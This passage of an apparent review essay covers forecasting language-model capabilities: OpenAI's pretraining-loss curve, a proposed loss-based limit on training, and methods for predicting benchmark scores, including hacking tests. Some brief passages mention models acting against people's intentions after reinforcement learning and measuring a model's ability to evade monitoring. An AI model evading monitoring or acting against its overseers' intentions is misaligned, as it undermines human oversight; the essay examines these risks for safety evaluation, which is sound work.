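Which row to use now depends on what caused the break. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers one possible explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Outsiders usually estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another one. gw regards this explanation as the null hypothesis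 and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the recent rate is partly a one-off, and the middle row is a better guide than the last. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company that had not stalled would have less to catch up on. But catching up does not easily explain why Anthropic's loss started falling faster at all.

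Two broader measures of ability also show no break in early 2026. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and the other is METR's own index. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason in a note that Techkoll describes. Models differ not only in loss but also in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Both indices allow models to use extra tokens, so scores can rise when loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of tokens and its recent gains mostly from pretraining, the indices could have risen steadily throughout.

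This is only a hypothesis, but it also fits the earlier mismatch. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that several measures of ability began improving faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. Since then, loss has improved faster without a matching change in the indices. A forecaster who used either loss or the indices to predict when the other would change would have been wrong both times.

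### Code, training data and tokenizers

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall without a matching improvement in anything else. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

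Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides the best evidence against Ord's objection. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture of text. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it. The three measures correlated strongly, so a model that predicts code well usually predicts other text well too. The choice of measure also made little difference to the results. However, individual datasets agreed less well, and Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models, which might have shifted further towards code.

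More generally, differences in training data make losses hard to compare. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of a model recipe and a text collection from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, because a model can do well on such a dataset simply by having trained on similar text. By that measure, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han doubt that data has been as important at the frontier. If it has, much of the progress there came from changes in training data, and loss would be a poor way to measure it.

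A change of tokenizer can hide progress or exaggerate it. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the switch. If a passage of code has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token gives a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 1.01 per token. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 per token would then be an 11% reduction in total loss, but the chart would show an improvement of less than 1%.

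To compare losses across tokenizers, researchers usually divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, which do not depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov's figures include such a correction. The correction would not affect most of OpenAI's break if the models on either side of February 2026 share a tokenizer, but it could change how flat the preceding years look, and therefore how sharp the break is.

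### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. With a limit at 0.70, for example, a company planning a model with an expected loss of 0.69 would first have to show that it had reached the milestone.

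Loss is practical for this purpose because a company can estimate it before paying for the training run, whereas it can test what a model does only after training it. Measuring loss also requires no elicitation, so a weak prompt cannot make a strong model look safe. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considers loss a much better basis than compute because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for better training methods. Cotra calls loss a natural metric for many possible schemes.

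Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its overall ability score was well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to 机器之心. Loss and ability therefore improved together. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values.

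Kaplan welcomes the disclosure and values loss as a forecasting tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses an ability index that Anthropic calculates internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
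| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also points to the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. This does not contradict Du and colleagues, who compared models straight after pretraining. But people use post-trained models, and those are the ones that could do harm.

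The second drawback is that companies could manipulate the figure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that changes in training could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens zero probability, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Less extreme versions would be enough. If one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.14, which is more than the difference between 0.76 and 0.68.

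Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that Anthropic also raised a related problem, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

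Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" partly answers the first objection, but he and Kaplan would still have to agree on what those are. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but measuring them requires at least a partly trained model, so they give later warning than a forecast of loss.

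### Which skill arrives at which loss

Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves the harder half of the problem, which is to work out what a model at that loss will be able to do. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss is a fair description of the public record. The known matches between loss and ability are these:

| Loss | Ability | When people made the match |
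|---|---|---|
| About 2.2 on Du and colleagues' text | Better than guessing on two exams and two sets of mathematics problems | After testing models on both sides |
| About 0.76 on OpenAI's code | Groundbreaking mathematics | After the results |
| 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's code | "Further transformative capabilities" | Before the fact |

Only the last is a forecast, and it doesn't specify a skill. Pachocki's post is more specific in suggesting that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This gives a field and a year, but because of the word "conceivably", a 2027 without such advances would not prove it wrong.

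Tracking pretraining loss could have given some warning of the mathematics results. An evaluator inside OpenAI who was watching the curve when Spud arrived in about March 2026 would have seen that its loss was well below the old trend. gw guesses that the model behind one of the results was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. If so, it came five or six months after Spud, and the evaluator could have had up to half a year's notice that something unusual was happening, while the broad indices showed nothing unusual. That is a point in favour of tracking loss, but one model below the trend could have been a fluke, and the evaluator could not have told from the curve whether to expect gains in mathematics, cyberattacks or biology. The warning would have justified testing everything more often, but the evaluator would not have known which safeguards to build first.

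Loss on a narrower body of text, such as expert discussions of computer security or laboratory methods, could be more informative. Ivanov found that individual datasets agree less closely than broad mixtures, which suggests that these narrower measures carry some information of their own. Predicting a skill from them would still require knowing the loss at which it appears, and for a skill that no model yet has, there is no data from models that have passed that threshold.

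It is also unclear how large the step to Pachocki's range really is. Arora and Goyal's theory ties ability to excess loss, the part above the minimum, and nobody knows that minimum for OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the excess if the minimum is 0.3, but 38% if it is 0.6. Steps of the same size on the published curve could therefore bring very different gains in ability.

A testable forecast would name a task, a success rate and a range of loss on a fixed test set before the next model finishes training. For example, a lab could predict that no model with a loss above 0.72 will complete a certain simulated network attack in more than one attempt out of ten, and that every model with a loss below 0.68 will complete it in at least half. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to register such forecasts because they have the loss figures, the earlier models and the tests.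 A few correct forecasts would be better evidence that loss can give warning of new skills than any number of matches between loss and skill found afterwards. Without such forecasts, almost any impressive result from a model with a loss of 0.69 would appear to confirm Pachocki's prediction.

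## Forecasting a large model's scores from smaller training runs

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would write code, using only information it had before the run began. The predictions came from a scaling ladder, a series of models that a developer trains with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute. The developer tests the small models, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the size of the planned model. Because the small runs are much cheaper, the forecast can be ready before the developer pays for the large one.

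### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a curve fitted to smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI also accurately forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems scored by running the model's answers. This measure followed a power law in compute.

The published coding result covers problems that were relatively easy to forecast. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and showed the result for the third-easiest group. Several smaller models could already solve these problems often enough for OpenAI to measure their pass rates. The forecast therefore shows that OpenAI could predict how fast an existing ability would improve, but it is not evidence that the company could predict when a model would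 first solve problems that all earlier models had failed.

The same document reports that scores on Hindsight Neglect, the task about judging bets, had fallen as models grew but rose with GPT-4. A forecast from the smaller models would have missed this rise.

### How errors enter a two-step forecast

Many ladder forecasts predict loss from compute and then predict the score from loss:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

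*C* is training compute, *L*∞ is the lowest possible loss, *b* is the score from guessing, and *a* + *b* is the highest possible score. The score follows an S-shaped curve as the loss changes, and the curve is steepest at *L*₀. The developer fits the constants to the small models' results.

A small error in forecasting the loss can cause a large error in forecasting the score. Suppose a score rises from 10% at a loss of 0.855 to 50% at 0.80 and 90% at 0.745. If the developer forecasts a loss of 0.80 and the model only reaches 0.82, the score will be 31% instead of 50%, although the loss forecast was wrong by less than 3%.

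Even a perfect loss forecast leaves some error in the predicted scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used S-shaped curves to predict scores on 66 tasks from each model's true loss, and the predictions were off by 3.6 percentage points on average. A neural network that used the loss on individual tokens, together with scores from the first fifth of each training run, was off by 2.0 points. A version that used only the early scores also beat the S-shaped curves on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Average loss evidently discards information about what a model can do. For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues had already identified one missing piece, the probability the model gives to the wrong options.

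The S-shaped curves had about four times as much error on model families with different designs and training data as on new runs of the models used to fit them. A developer that changes its recipe between the ladder and the large model should expect less accurate forecasts too.

### How often scores follow a clean curve

Two research groups seem to have reached opposite conclusions about whether such forecasts work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly enough for a simple formula to relate loss to score. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

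The results also depended on which text was used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured it on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

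Trends also differed between projects for three of the ten tasks that two projects shared. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

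Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were much more successful. Working at Apple, they carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They skipped loss altogether and related the score *Q* directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

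The exact-match formula gives the same shape if loss falls towards zero as a power of compute. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 20% to 40%, the next two tenfold increases will raise it to 59% and then 74%. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the score so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, a score of 40% becomes 20%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, which is about 14 months of growth if compute increases fivefold a year. The average error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-step forecasts of the kind Meta had used for Llama 3 were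 off by more than 4. On one benchmark, a two-step curve fitted the small models better than a more flexible direct curve but gave a worse forecast, so a close fit to the small models is weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The groups studied different tasks under different conditions. For their main forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues used one mixture of training data and a fixed ratio of training text to parameters. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because these made the fit worse. Lourie and colleagues re-examined a project that used several training datasets and included some tasks from BIG-bench. Krajewski and colleagues warn that mixed tests like BIG-bench can produce steps or reversals.

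Their own results show how much the forecasts depend on the training data. When they trained the same models on C4 alone, scores on eight tasks still followed smooth curves, but the models stayed at chance on coding and mathematics. A developer who trained a ladder on such data and then added code to the large model's training data would have had no forecast of its coding ability.

Poorly tuned small models are another source of irregular results. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied how loss scales in models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible with only four combinations of settings at each size. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. For the smallest models, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million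 parameters. A researcher who tries four random combinations has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smallest model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With so little tuning, the small models will often look worse than they should, which distorts the curve.

Both groups can therefore be right. Clean curves are common when a developer keeps the recipe fixed, tunes every model well and picks tasks on which the small models have already begun to succeed. The developer can control the recipe and the tuning, but warning matters most for abilities that small models lack, and the direct formula cannot use scores at the floor.

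### Measuring or advancing an ability that small models seem to lack

When small models score zero, a forecaster can look for rare successes with a larger test or with repeated sampling, as in Hu and colleagues' PassUntil method. They trained models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used the tiny success rates to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question, because easy questions reach their ceiling while hard ones are still near zero. For questions that the small models almost never passed, they used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

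| Test | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and general text | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.31% | 0.26% |

These results are impressive for scores so close to zero, but the forecast covered only a small increase in compute. Since Hu and colleagues increased training text in proportion to parameters, the largest model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the one before it. That equals seven months of progress if compute grows fivefold a year.

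They made no forecasts for the tasks on which success grew faster than their formula allows. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that its success depends mainly on the best one. If a mechanism that is weak in small models improves quickly with scale, it will eventually overtake the others, and a curve fitted to the small models will underestimate the large model's success. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the scores better than the original, but it also had more adjustable constants, so the better fit is only modest support for the idea.

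Fine-tuning takes another approach, which is to bring the ability forward. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that when they trained models further on examples of a task, scores began to rise in weaker models than before. More examples moved the jump to weaker models still. If *L* is a model's pretraining loss and *D* is the number of examples, they describe the score as

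$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\;0\big), \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

The score stays at *B* until loss falls below *E*(*D*), and then it rises. The researchers fine-tune copies of small models on different numbers of examples and find the loss at which each score starts to rise. They then extrapolate *E*(*D*) down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a larger model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

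Snell and colleagues fitted this formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured the compute lead by comparing the strongest model they needed for a successful forecast with the first model to show the ability:

| Test | Compute lead | Equivalent time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
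| MMLU | 4.3× | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 5 months |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. This margin is generous. Under the Chinchilla formula, 0.1 is about the difference in loss between models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. A forecast could therefore succeed with an error equivalent to a fourfold difference in compute, although many of the errors were much smaller.

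They also tried a harder case with Llama 2. Its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding test. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta has not released a Llama 2 model of that size, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

Snell and colleagues note that their leads are much smaller than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's GPT-4 coding forecast, which was for an ability that smaller models already had. They also doubt that fine-tuning would help as much with tasks that require a model to combine many skills, such as working as an agent.

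### Hinted scaling laws

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes the test easier without changing the model. The evaluator gives the model part of a correct solution and increases the amount in small steps. A small model that always fails the original test may succeed once it has seen enough of the solution, and its scores at different hint levels show how far it is from succeeding alone.

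Van Adrichem and colleagues used reference solutions to give the model hints in three ways. These solutions leave out the final answer, so the model still has to finish the work. Truncation gives the model the beginning of the solution. Masking gives it the whole solution with some words hidden. In logit mixing, a stronger teacher model receives the solution and influences which token the weaker model writes next.

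Scores rose smoothly with the hint level *H*, where zero means the original test. The researchers fit one formula to every model at every hint level:

$$\text{score}(C,H) = \max\Big(F,\; s_0 + (s_1-s_0)\,\sigma\big(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*F* is a floor for models that hardly ever succeed, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. Compute and hints are added together inside σ, so more help has the same effect as more compute, at a fixed rate of exchange. Once the researchers know that rate, they can set *H* to zero and calculate the score a larger model would get without help.

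An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the floor and lower limit are zero, the upper limit is 100%, and two small models get these scores:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 5% | 73% |

The calculation uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the sum inside σ. Given the whole solution as a hint, the two models have log-odds of −1 and 1, so ten times the compute adds 2. Going from half the solution to the whole raises the larger model's log-odds from −3 to 1, so half the solution adds 4 and the whole solution adds 8. For a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs and given no hint, the forecast is the larger model's 1, minus 8 for the missing hint, plus 6 for three tenfold increases in compute. This gives −1, or a score of 27%. The calculation doesn't use the unhinted scores, which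 are too close to zero to measure well.

The main test used Delphi, an openly available series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K, every model below 10²² FLOPs scored 2% or less, while the largest scored 25.9%. The hinted law, using logit mixing and fitted only to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to 10²² FLOPs. The hinted forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute, which would take more than four years at fivefold growth a year. A longer forecast used only the three smallest models, which had 5,600 times less compute than the largest.

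Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested families of released models on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. For these tests, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across all the families and tests, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points.

The figure of 21 points partly reflects how badly the standard method fails when it has almost nothing to fit. From two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero, it predicted a score of almost 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. A two-step forecast on Delphi was also inaccurate, with errors of 16 to 24 points when the researchers used only the small models. Adding scores from 11 stronger outside models fixed the S-shaped curve, but small errors in the predicted loss still led to poor forecasts.

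A median error of 4.3 points would be useful, but the researchers made all the forecasts after the largest models already existed, and they chose their formula after seeing scores from whole model families. A forecast registered before a developer trained the large model would be a much stronger test.

The results also depend on careful measurement. The logit-mixing forecasts on Delphi had an average error of 3.3 points with three training runs at most compute levels, compared with 10.2 points with the original ladder, which had mostly single runs. When extrapolating beyond ten times the compute, truncation and masking were each considerably off, one too low and the other too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled out.

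Some hints raise a model's score without indicating how close it is to solving the problems on its own. If the evaluator gives away the right answer on half the questions, every model that scores zero without help will score 50%. A good hint leaves some work that a more capable model does better. The model must also be able to use the hint, and most of the Delphi models made little use of truncation. Even when given the whole solution, those below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12%.

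Forecasts can also use reference solutions, without requiring the model to answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each token of expert solutions, giving extra weight to informative tokens such as rare words. Measurements from early in a training run predicted later scores across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it.

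### Requirements, and use on dangerous abilities

All these methods work best when the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones. Outsiders rarely have such a ladder and usually have to rely on the scores of public models. The other requirements differ:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Largest increase in compute covered |
|---|---|---|
| Direct formula (Krajewski and colleagues) | Small models that already score above chance | 6.7× |
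| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | A fast automatic check and up to 100,000 attempts per question | 2.6× |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Access to the small models' weights and training examples for the task | 4.3× |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Reference solutions, several runs per size and, for logit mixing, a suitable teacher | 5,600× |

The last column allows only a rough comparison, because fine-tuning predicts when scores will start to rise, while the other methods predict the scores themselves.

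None of these four groups tested its method on a dangerous ability. Snell and colleagues give biological risk and malicious software as reasons for their work, but they used ordinary benchmarks. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not explore hints for safety tests, but they consider doing so especially worthwhile. For agentic tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there.

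Repeated sampling would be too expensive for many such tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 100,000 attempts at a single scenario would cost at least $300 million. Hints could make testing much cheaper. On two sets of very weak models, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five or six ordinary attempts, although the problems were mathematics and exam questions.

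Fine-tuning would require a developer to train models to do the dangerous task and then protect those models from theft. A side benefit is that it would show what someone else could achieve by fine-tuning the same model.

Hints require a correct solution, so somebody must already be able to do the task. That is realistic for many simulated cyberattacks, where evaluators could replay part of an expert's successful attempt. It is much harder for biological weapons, because a complete solution would itself be dangerous. Evaluators cannot give such hints for an attack that no person or model has yet managed.

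## Forecasts from comparisons across public models

Observational scaling uses the published scores of hundreds of existing models, of many sizes and from many developers, in place of new training runs. Regulators and independent researchers can therefore use it even though they have no scaling ladder for a company's next model. Compute alone is a poor way to compare models trained with different recipes, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume that all models share a few underlying abilities and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

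### From benchmark scores to a forecast

The analysis began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis reduced the eight scores to a few numbers. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming.

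Two formulas connect these components to compute and to the task that the forecaster cares about:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \sigma(\beta\cdot S+\alpha)$$

*S* is the model's list of three ability values, *C* is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for its family *f*. The weights β and the constant α are specific to the target task and the same for every family. σ is the S-shaped function from the hinted scaling law. Within each family, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. The second formula does not use compute, so it also works for models like GPT-4, whose developer keeps its training compute secret.

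Ruan and colleagues put all the models on one chart by estimating how much compute a model from the Llama 2 family would need to match each of them. If a model from another family trained with 10²² FLOPs is as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³, it goes on the chart at 10²³.

### Tests on stronger models

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the 30 stronger models. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. With this many models, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves. The ability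 measure often predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, even when the curve was fitted to models that did only slightly better than chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse.

Ordinary benchmarks also predicted performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many rounds. The fit weighted programming skill heavily. But the predictions were tested on only two held-out models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, for one set of agent tasks, and on GPT-4 alone for the other.

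Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1. The predictions for the four emergent tasks held up, which is the best evidence for such forecasts.

Even this success gives limited warning, because the model already had to exist. The researchers needed Llama 3.1's scores on ordinary benchmarks before they could predict how well it would unscramble words. An evaluator can use the method to predict how a new model will probably do on a test that nobody has run on it yet. Predicting the performance of a model that nobody has trained requires a separate forecast of its general ability.

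In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) also questions what the components measure, arguing that the main one is largely a stand-in for model size and that the method treats errors in the benchmarks as differences in ability. Kearns fitted an alternative in which size affects ability, and ability affects scores with some random error. It predicted benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach and adds a range of likely scores for each untested model, which a safety team would need to know how far to trust a forecast.

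### Dated forecasts, and what happened

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made forecasts for models that did not yet exist. They focused on the frontier, the best score that any model had reached by a given date, because the best model is the most likely to bring new dangers.

They compared six methods. Each began with either training compute or release date. From there it predicted the benchmark score directly, or first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted that into a score. The general measure was either Ruan and colleagues' first component or a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Pimpale and colleagues tried all six on 38 older models, repeatedly fitting to earlier releases and predicting later ones. The typical errors for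 frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| General measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably did well because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. The real forecasts used release date to predict Arena rating, and Arena rating to predict score, since nearly every leading model had a public rating. There was a low forecast for models in a simple set-up and a high one based on the best public results. The set-up can make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in the simple set-up and 62% in the best public one.

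These were the forecasts for January 2026, next to the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025:

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | none | no comparable score |

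The high forecast for software was about 6 points too optimistic, which is within the error of the earlier trials. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* describes 80.9% as the record at the time. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model to reach 90% in about March 2026, but Codesota's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists a score of 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in February. Their curve assumed that scores could reach 100%, but scores would level off below that if some of the problems are faulty or nearly impossible.

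The hacking forecast was far too low. The 89% comes from Anthropic's own runs on 35 of the 40 challenges. Even if the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 78%, well above the high forecast. The low forecast may have been late too. TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, four months earlier than forecast, though it is unclear how simple the set-up was. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that models would reach 90% in about December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, solved every challenge on the first attempt, according to AI World. A company that had planned to have safeguards ready by December would have been at least eight months late.

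Pimpale and colleagues had warned of both likely causes. They fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models. Few people had yet tried hard to elicit models' best performance on Cybench, so the "best public results" understated what those models could do.

The RE-Bench forecast is hard to assess. The forecast was for a graded score, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives pass rates (62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6), which do not show by how much a model passed. The forecast was also very imprecise, with a 95% interval for matching the expert baseline that ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

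### The best score at a given compute

Forecasts by date depend on the pace of the whole industry. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can do after the best current post-training. They used about 7,000 versions of open models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, because the highest scores included too many outliers. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, for example, the curves give 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

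They then tested whether the boundary stayed the same over time. They fitted it to models from one period, usually three months long, and counted how many models from the next period scored above it. If the boundary had not moved, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above it. The share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks, but on mathematics more of the newer models scored above the boundary than expected.

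The two-point margin is a weak test of whether a boundary is too high, because a boundary that no model ever reached would also be off by only two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that penalises a boundary for being too far from the scores, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. They also tested 2,400 models that were missing from the original data, some from as late as March 2026. Most of the exceptions were again in mathematics.

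The best score that a model with 13 billion parameters could be expected to reach in mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Longer training may explain part of the change, since a model of the same size can be trained with far more compute. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where post-training adds much more.

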